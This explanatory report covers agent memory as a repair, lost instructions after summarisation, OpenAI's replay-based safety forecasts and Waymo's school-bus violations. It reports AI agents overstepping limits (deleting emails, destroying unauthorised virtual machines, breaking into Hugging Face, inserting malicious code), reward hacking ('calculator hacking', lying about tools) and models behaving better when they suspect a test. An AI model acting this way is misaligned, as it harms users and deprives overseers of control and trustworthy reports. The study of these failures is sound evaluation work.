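*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents can use memory to learn from their failures. The three researchers tested Spark, a shared memory store sold by the company they work for.

The agent played a bank's customer service representative, and another model played the customer. The agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and it solved a task only if its actions left the bank's database in exactly the right state. Tablan and colleagues gave it 97 tasks, four times each. Its memory started empty, and it attempted every task once before starting the second round.

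They compared three versions of the agent. All of them could search the policy documents, but the first had no memory. The second received only a pass or fail result after each conversation and wrote its own lessons. The third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

| | No memory | Pass-or-fail verdict | Verdict and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large: average success | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
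| Mistral Large: tasks solved at least once | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5: average success | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5: tasks solved at least once | 40 | Not tested | 62 |

For Mistral Large, the verdict alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times the original, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The improvement came after the first round, as expected if memory was responsible. With corrections, Mistral Large went from 9 tasks solved in the first round to 23 in the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48.

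Mistral Large with corrections also solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without memory. However, it solved three of the 22 in the first round, before it could have stored any lesson from them. It solved 13 of the 22 only once in four attempts, so many of these successes were unreliable.

By the fourth round, the store should have held a verified rule for every task, but Mistral Large still failed 74 of the 97 and Claude Sonnet 5 failed 49. Either the agent didn't find the right rule, or it found the rule and couldn't carry it out. The second explanation could account for many of the failures, because in earlier tests even the best models solved only about 40% of the tasks with the essential documents included in their instructions.

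The experiment mainly shows that agents can retain a lesson about a task they have already attempted. It gives no evidence that lessons carried over to different tasks. Near the end of the first round, an agent could already search the lessons from dozens of other tasks, but first-round results were close to those without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on its own rule.

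Retention is still valuable, since most repairs aim to stop the same failure from happening again. The customer's wording also changed between conversations, so the agent had to recognise the situation each time. A real failure may return in a less recognisable form, such as a different script that wipes the same database.

Each version of the experiment ran only once, and the feedback was always correct. Real feedback is much less reliable. Kongsilp's polite customers, for example, thanked an agent that had failed. A company could get closer to the experiment's accurate feedback by storing lessons only from cases that an employee has checked.

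### Limits on what the agent may store

In a shared store, one wrong lesson can mislead every agent that retrieves it. Tablan and colleagues therefore restricted what their agents could write:

- The agent could save a lesson only after the conversation had ended and it had received the verdict.
- After a failure without a correction, it had to record what to avoid and not guess the right answer.
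- The main lesson had to be a specific rule of the form "when this happens, do that".
- Facts and explanations needed support from something the agent had looked up in that conversation.
- The agent was not to weaken a verified rule. If two similar situations needed different actions, it could combine them in one rule that explained how to tell them apart.
- Names and account numbers had to stay out of the store.

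Software enforced two of these restrictions. It ignored any attempt to save a lesson during a conversation and, after a correction, rejected a rule that left out an essential detail, such as a product name or an amount. The other restrictions were mostly instructions to the model, which might not follow them. Spark also filters out malicious and low-quality entries, merges duplicates and removes old lessons, with no human review in this experiment.

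The experiment used all the safeguards together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. The protection for verified rules could also cause trouble outside the laboratory, because agents would be told to preserve a rule even if the verdict was wrong or the bank had since changed its policy.

### Sharing lessons between models

Developers often replace their models, so a lesson lasts longer if the next model can use it too. Tablan and colleagues tested something close to this with two models, letting each read, but not add to, the memory store the other had built from corrections.

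Mistral Large improved from 6.4% to 28.9% with Claude Sonnet 5's store, compared with the 24% it reached with its own store in the fourth round. Even Claude Sonnet 5, the much stronger model, improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's store. The two had learned to solve different tasks, so each store contained something useful to the other model.

The test used the same 97 tasks, so it shows that lessons can transfer between models, but not whether they transfer to new problems. It also didn't compare an older model with its successor.

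Tablan and colleagues cite research on a system called MemCollab, which found that a model can perform worse with another model's memory than with none. The lessons in that memory can contain shortcuts that suit only the model that wrote them.

Some of the banking results may be examples of this. Claude Sonnet 5 solved one task in three of four attempts without memory, but in none with Mistral Large's store. On another task, its own store seemed to be the problem. The model succeeded three times without memory, never with its own lessons, and all four times with Mistral Large's. With 97 tasks and only four attempts at each, chance could produce a few patterns like these.

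### How recording a failure can encourage it

When an agent's command fails, its software normally adds the command and the error message to the conversation so that the model can try something else. Gumaan (2026) found in *Feedback That Backfires* that this can instead make the model more likely to repeat the failed command. Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, on simulated office tasks such as finding a contact or writing a file. The models had four possible commands to choose from, and adding the failure to the conversation raised the average probability of choosing the failed one from 6% to 54%.

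The models tended to copy text already in their context. To test this explanation, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the command had been recorded. Most of the effect remained, so it came mainly from the command itself. Adding an instruction not to repeat failed commands made no measurable difference to these probabilities. Replacing the command with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

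Gumaan then let one of the models attempt 24 tasks by itself, with different records of its failures.

| What happened after a failed command | Failures that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the command and the error | 31% | 42% |
| It also had an instruction not to repeat failures | 24% | 58% |
| It saw a description without the command | 16% | 33% |
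| It saw no record of the failure | 80% | 33% |
| It saw the command and the error, and software blocked exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

The model repeated mistakes most often, by a wide margin, when it had no record of them. It always chose its most likely next word, so when the software deleted the record of a failure, the model was back in the same situation and usually made the same mistake. An agent that starts every session without memory is in a similar position, although most models choose words with some randomness.

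The description and the block both reduced exact repeats of mistakes, but neither helped the model solve more tasks, perhaps because it was too weak to find the right command. The instruction did help it solve more tasks, but Gumaan couldn't explain why.

These results concern a record within one session rather than a lesson from an earlier one, and the effect was weaker in the larger models of each family. Gumaan didn't test any model close in size to those in commercial products. But the finding raises a question about Spark, because its agents had to write down the exact action that failed after an uncorrected failure. Mistral Large still improved when it had only verdicts to learn from, though its notes on successes could explain that. Until somebody tests this directly, it would be sensible to describe the mistake and name the right action if it is known, without quoting the failed command.

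### What gets lost in a summary

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software usually has a model summarise the conversation, then continues with only the summary. This is called compaction. In effect, the agent starts a new session with the summary as its memory.

Compaction can remove an instruction that the agent still needs. In an inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, when the user typed something like "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary left out the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with two of the 25 in which the summary kept it.

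Wang and colleagues then placed instructions like this in much longer tests, and on average only 17% survived. They lengthened many of these tests by joining unrelated conversations, which probably made the instructions easier to lose. But even in a set of real programming tasks, no method preserved more than 29% of the instructions already present.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries kept more here, 81% of the users' 269 requirements, but the losses were uneven.

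| Kind of requirement | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should leave alone | 36.8% |

Lessons from failures, such as "ask before deleting" or "don't touch the live database", usually belong in one of the last two rows. An agent that forgets what to build can often work it out from the files it has already written, but those files don't show what it was supposed to leave alone.

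Salle and colleagues also gave agents a programming test with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing about one rule and the tenth was missing about two, although the summarization prompt included an instruction to keep the user's constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7. For most models, more frequent compaction had little effect on test scores, so a developer who looked only at scores would not have noticed the missing rules.

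Repeated summaries make the problem worse because each one is based on the previous one. Zahn and Chana simulated a project with 20 unusual constraints, such as using servers only in the European Union. They found that 91% of the constraints remained after the first summary, 62% after the second and 46% after the third, yet the model continued as confidently as before.

A loss like this could be dangerous in medicine. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) gives the example of a medical agent whose summary omits a patient's penicillin allergy and which then recommends a related antibiotic. When the researchers tested a common form of compaction on the configurations of 50 real agents, only half of the safety constraints remained.

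Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of the user's constraints by having a separate program collect them and attach them to the summary, so they weren't cut to make room for other information. An instruction file can also preserve constraints if the agent's software reloads it after every summary.

### When memory is a good enough repair

A stored lesson can take effect in the next session, whereas GPT-5.5 still had the goblin habit after OpenAI found the cause. People can also read a stored lesson, unlike a change to a model's weights, and delete it if it causes trouble. Memory is therefore well suited to preferences and to facts about a particular project.

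A lesson stored in memory should remain after the model is replaced, but only if the memory store survives. Anthropic moved users to a new memory system in 2026. That August, it told anyone who thought Claude had forgotten something to export their old memory by 9 September and paste the missing part back in.

Memory is too weak to be the only protection against an irreversible mistake. In the inbox experiment, repeating the user's instruction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. That would be a good result for a rule about writing style, but not for one about deleting someone's emails. If the email program had required the user to approve each deletion, it would not have mattered whether the agent remembered the rule.

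A developer can check whether a stored lesson works by repeating the failed task many times, with and without the lesson, and varying the wording of the request. The test should include similar tasks to which the lesson doesn't apply, in case the agent uses it too widely. The developer should also record whether the agent retrieved the lesson each time. If the agent didn't retrieve it, the lesson may need a better description of when it applies. If the agent retrieved it and made the same mistake anyway, the problem needs a different kind of repair.

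## Replaying real conversations before a release

Repeating a failed task shows whether a model still fails at it, but somebody has to know about the failure first. To find unknown failures, OpenAI uses AI models to search its records of real conversations for signs of trouble. Before a release, it also has the new model respond to old conversations to see what goes wrong.

### Searching for users who became unhappy

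*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using OpenAI's reasoning models as judges. The models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse, then try to determine whether ChatGPT caused it. They score each problem's severity from 0 to 7 and group similar problems.

One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, which could have meant a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and wrote the macro without asking or suggesting a backup. The user then complained that the macro had deleted all their data. Without that complaint, the judge would have had little reason to think the macro was wrong.

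Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec. That makes them a good place to look, but most violations could still be in other conversations. Suppose the mood worsens in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The judges would find at most two of the 11 violations.

The search is also biased towards failures that upset people. Like Cursor's user feedback, it would miss flattery that users enjoy and bad code that they haven't tested. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a message asking somebody for a gift card, a common request in romance scams. The judges examined the conversation only because the messages expressed distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch, and they might have missed a scammer who wrote cheerfully.

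As a check, Sheahan compared the judges' findings with what people already knew about several models. Without being told what to look for, the judges found that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. This is evidence that the judges can detect known differences, but weaker evidence that they can find faults nobody has noticed.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's second method, published in June 2026, doesn't depend on anyone becoming unhappy. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

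1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations and removes identifying information.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, discarding the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. The candidate, the model OpenAI is thinking of releasing, writes a new reply.
4. AI models search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and count the familiar ones.
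5. If OpenAI releases the candidate, it repeats the count on real conversations and compares the results.

The candidate writes its own replies, so the simulation can reveal a fault that the old model never had. The simulation can also measure things other than safety. For example, OpenAI could count how often a candidate mentions goblins without knowing why it does so.

OpenAI's older tests, which it calls "challenging prompts", come from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the tests can't show how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use.

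Models also have difficulty telling a replay from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. Across six groups of conventional tests, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% as tests. This matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

The ChatGPT sample excludes people who don't let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and conversations with attached files. The replay also tests only one reply per conversation, so it can't show whether a user becomes dependent on the new model over several weeks. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't improve the forecasts much.

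### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively but registered those for GPT-5.4 in advance, which prevented them from adjusting the forecasts to fit the results.

The researchers filed the first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and filed new predictions on 20 April, a day before looking at the real rates. These predictions were still blind, but OpenAI couldn't have used them to decide whether to release GPT-5.4. The table shows some of them, as rates per 100,000 replies.

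| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it believed to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

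OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times larger.

OpenAI's most impressive result is that, when the rate of a prohibited kind of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). But three of their six errors concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the prompts could not predict a change in either direction.

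The 13 cases also exclude smaller changes, and a developer can't know before a release which changes will be large. When Williams and colleagues included all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16, a smaller margin than in the 13 cases.

An even simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its overall score was no better. It did better on behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with a smaller error for eight of 11. A forecast is most useful for spotting such changes, but a developer also needs to be able to trust it when it predicts one.

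To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have produced the same rates as real use, apart from chance. The rates differed by more than that, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that differences between the software used for replays and the software that runs ChatGPT caused the mismatch, and say they have since fixed this.

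Rates also changed from week to week while the same model was in use. For a typical behaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to system prompts may explain some of it. A developer who compares one week before a release with one week after it could therefore mistake ordinary variation for a successful fix.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and considers it a form of reward hacking. The researchers knew of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

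OpenAI's announcement is inconsistent about whether the simulation found the fault before release. One passage says it did, and another says it would have. Williams and colleagues make clear that their automated search found the fault after GPT-5.1's release, when they replayed GPT-5 conversations with the new model. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

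Calculator hacking was about three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, even though the fault was already known. The forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for that model, so a developer relying on it would have thought the problem was nearly gone. OpenAI found no calculator hacking in replays for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. That is encouraging, but after the earlier error it needs confirmation from real use.

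### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. By the 3/n rule, OpenAI would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Yet if 800 million people each had one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 80 times a week.

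OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common than that to be found. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. On that assumption, finding nothing rules out only new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

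A larger sample also produces more false alarms. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, a million replies will produce about ten false alarms, and someone has to check them all to find one real failure.

Developers therefore need to build tests for rare, serious failures by hand, often after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then built a new test from the hardest exercises in the collection used for the first, and hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts, but GPT-6 Astra never did.

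OpenAI had penalised cheating in Astra's other training tasks, but it hadn't trained the model on copies of this test. The result suggests that the effect of that training carried over to a new situation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found limits to this in a related test, in which the agent seemed to have internet access by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, in some of which it tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the rules more clearly forbade internet access, it took malicious actions in two of 500 attempts. Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, which makes it harder to know what it would do in a real one.

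Tests built from users' complaints can also be too narrow. In its test of factual errors flagged by users, OpenAI records both whether a new model repeats the flagged error and whether it makes any error at all. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but made only slightly fewer errors overall. A developer who measured only the flagged errors would have overestimated the improvement.

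### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replaying an agent's session is harder because the agent uses tools as well as writing text. A candidate with access to the real tools might delete a real database during the test. If it had no tools, developers would learn little about what it would do with them.

OpenAI's solution is to have another model invent the tools' responses. This simulator has access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past tool responses, and read-only versions of online services. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a judge a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which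 is about what guessing would produce.

In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73 for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, but it doesn't prove that Astra was twice as safe.

Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. When OpenAI left out the replays in which either model expressed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags, although the remaining replays could include some in which a model suspected a test without writing that down.

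The judge also relies on a model's written reasoning to identify misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal it. Some flags could therefore be missing because the judge didn't recognise the failures. Real use is a better check, but only if somebody can see what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

### What outside auditors can do without the logs

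OpenAI can't hand its users' private conversations to outside researchers, but auditors can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the results with real use.

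The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about three. In a comparison of three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat conversations also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to the real rate, so outsiders with early access to the model might have discovered the fault.

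WildChat is much less useful for agents. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, whereas a coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls.

Auditors may also lack time and access to a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, hiding the reasoning from the judge increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though forecasts of hidden uncertainty became much worse. Only OpenAI could calculate these errors, because no one else knew the real rates.

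Petri, a tool published by Anthropic, has a similar purpose, but it generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour instead of replaying real ones. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two methods ranked the same model higher in 53 of 55 pairs.

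This could mean that a model's behaviour in ordinary chats predicts how it behaves when the stakes are high. But Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, in which case the agreement is weaker evidence for this. The judge was an OpenAI model and may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Whether a bad forecast stops a release

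A replay prevents harm only if a bad result leads the developer to delay, retrain or restrict the model. OpenAI says that Deployment Simulation has informed "mitigations and deployment decisions", but its announcement includes no example of a decision that changed as a result.

Replays of employees' coding sessions predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when employees used it. In one session, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran destructive clean-up commands on three others without asking. Sol also scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on a separate test of whether the models avoided overwriting users' work (0.83 compared with 0.88).

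OpenAI released Sol anyway and advised users to supervise it, especially on long coding tasks. It noted that severe actions were still rare and promised more research on preventing them. Users later reported losing files. The release may still have been reasonable, since the model was also more capable. But the forecast had been right, and the immediate protection for users was largely a warning, which is a weak action.

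For ChatGPT, the replays predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise by 40%, from about 0.05% of replies to 0.07%. OpenAI decided that this met its "safety bar" but, as with its mental health tests, gave no figure for the bar.

OpenAI tightened its process after the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra announces alignment tests that can block a model even from use inside the company. Such tests are a stronger safeguard than a forecast for managers to consider, but the announcement doesn't specify what result would block a model.

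Bad results led to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but that case doesn't show that a forecast from replayed conversations can stop a release.

A public record of one fault from start to finish would be better evidence. It would include the forecast, the limit set in advance, the decision to retrain, the new forecast and the rate after release. OpenAI could have published part of such a record for GPT-5.5. It reported that its April 2026 replays had predicted the model would be slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several ways, though nearly always at low severity. By July the company had changed its simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare its ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened. It promised to prioritise such comparisons for future models.

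## Waymo's repeated failures to stop for school buses

In Austin, Texas, outsiders could check whether an AI company's repair had worked, whereas OpenAI can compare its forecasts only with its own private records. From August 2025, cameras on the city's school buses recorded driverless taxis from Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated the taxis' software in November, and the school district continued to count illegal passes.

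American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. Texas drivers must stop for these signals and stay stopped. Every state has a similar law, but drivers break these laws an estimated 42 million times a year (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

### How the district counted

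All 519 of the Austin Independent School District's buses have cameras. Software sends footage of possible violations to a contractor, whose staff discard the cases that don't seem to break the law. The district's police review the rest and mail a citation to the vehicle's owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, so Waymo doesn't decide which cases count as violations.

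No bus drivers had reported Waymo to the district's police. The police found the violations by searching old footage after an incident in Atlanta made the news, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Similarly, hospital case notes reveal far more harm than staff report.

In Atlanta on 22 September, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it near children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), notes that there had probably been other incidents, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

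FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the first 19 violations in the district occurred between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports that the next occurred on 1 December.

| Date | Event | Violations in Austin so far |
|---|---|---|
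| 5 November 2025 | Waymo assures the district that software updates are in place, and starts installing a repair | 14 |
| 14 November | Fifth violation since the letter | 19 |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing the repair | 19 |
| 1 December | Another violation | 20 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles | 20 |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | Three more violations | 23 |
| 12 January 2026 | Another, after a remote worker's mistake | 24 |
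| 14 January | Another, involving a bus on a special-needs route | 25 |
| 25 March | Another violation | 26 |

The district announced the first 24 incidents. The last two totals add one incident reported by federal investigators and one from Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. There may be others that nobody has made public.

Published totals differ mainly because they have different cutoff dates. Blad's figure of 23, from late January, matches the total before 12 January. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, still gave 19, a year after the district had reported that number. NHTSA lists only eight citations from Austin in its latest summary and keeps its total confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) compared the eight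 with the 19 and couldn't explain the difference.

### What the software update repaired

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a regression in a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars had long included a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that was waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and moved it on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The two parts of the system had seemed acceptable separately but caused the fault together, as happened with the changes behind ChatGPT's flattery.

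Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating why its cars were passing school buses more often. The repair makes the cars prioritise staying still for a school bus over keeping out of another vehicle's way. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out the repair before the next regular release, and by 17 November every affected car had it.

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners, and some never take their cars to a dealer for the repair. Waymo owns all its cars and could update them remotely. It filed the recall more than three weeks after it had finished updating them, so the recall itself changed nothing in the cars. But the filing put the cause, the dates and the repair on the public record, and gave NHTSA a specific repair to check later. OpenAI voluntarily published a similar account of ChatGPT's flattery.

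In its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD cited five violations since Waymo's assurance as evidence that the updates weren't working. But all five happened while Waymo was still installing the repair, and the cars involved may not have had it yet. They show that the assurance was premature. The violations from 1 December onwards are much better evidence that the problem survived the repair.

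### Why one repair was not enough

Waymo's account suggests that the cars had more than one fault. The first event it attributes to the August release happened on 22 September, but the district had recorded violations since the first week of school. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault in that release, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 14 November, so at least seven are unexplained. Waymo may not yet have received or analysed the citations for some of these.

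The recall concerns cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then moved off too early. But some of the cars in Austin didn't stop at all, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The update could therefore have fixed the fault it addressed without fixing these failures.

In early December, Waymo and the district tried to collect better data together, because Waymo wanted to understand how the buses' lights and stop arms look under different conditions. The district provided its parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards.

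Waymo would have needed time to turn the data into new software, so those violations don't show that the exercise was useless. But a parking lot has no oncoming traffic or children running for the bus, so a car that recognises a stop arm there may still miss one on a busy road.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and stopped, as it should have. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop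 arms were still out. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus, and a fifth followed the Waymo car.

The November update couldn't have prevented this. It changed how the software chooses between staying still for a school bus and getting out of the way, but the rule to stay still applies only if the bus's signals are active, and the agent had wrongly told the software that they weren't.

Waymo could still make such a mistake less dangerous by changing how the car consults agents. For example, two agents could answer independently, which hospital safety experts would call an intermediate action. A stronger action would be to prevent the car from passing a school bus whenever its own sensors detect an extended stop arm, even if an agent says it can pass. But if the sensors were wrong, the car could block a road until somebody came to move it.

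School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the NTSB's report, which is preliminary and doesn't determine a probable cause. The report doesn't explain what the remote agent could see, or why the car needed an agent's help with a bus whose lights were flashing. If the agent had a poor view, another agent might make the same mistake, so retraining or dismissing this one would achieve little. The NTSB also hasn't linked the other violations to remote agents.

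### Whether Waymo should have stopped its service

In its letter, the district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. In one recent violation, a car had passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused to stop operating during those hours.

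Four days after the letter, NHTSA's head of defect investigations e-mailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused the service, fixed the software and planned a recall (the full e-mail is in Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, but the company kept its cars running.

Waymo argued that its cars were safe even though they had broken the law. None of the violations had led to a collision. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. It also said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. In January, after four more violations, it told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update.

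Given Waymo's crash record, the district's demand might have led to more pedestrian injuries overall if human drivers had replaced Waymo's cars for eight hours a day. But the record covers all of Waymo's driving, and a car can be safer than average overall but worse than average around school buses. Neither of the two claims about buses included a figure.

The lack of collisions is weak evidence, because even dangerous passes rarely hurt anyone. NHTSA counts 36 children killed by other vehicles near school buses from 2014 to 2023. If drivers passed stopped buses 42 million times a year over that period, that is about one death for every 12 million violations. Almost any driver, however careless, could therefore expect to commit a few dozen violations without killing anyone. The low risk per violation supports Waymo's view that an immediate shutdown was unnecessary. It also means that only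 a count of violations could show whether the repair was working.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, rejects judging safety by averages in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He argues that a driverless taxi should be at least as safe as a careful, competent human in every specific situation, and that the company should keep its cars out of any situation they can't handle until they can. The district publishes its bus stops and times, so Waymo could have routed its cars around them without suspending service for eight hours.

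Koopman also criticises Waymo's validation, the testing that is supposed to show that software is safe before it reaches the public. Waymo often cites the more than 100 million miles its cars have driven, but most of those miles were on earlier versions of the software. According to the recall report, a single release introduced the fault, which supports his criticism.

Koopman's count of three failures (the original software, the November update and the December recall) is less convincing, because the recall covered the update that Waymo had already installed. By then Waymo had tried one repair and described it to the public twice.

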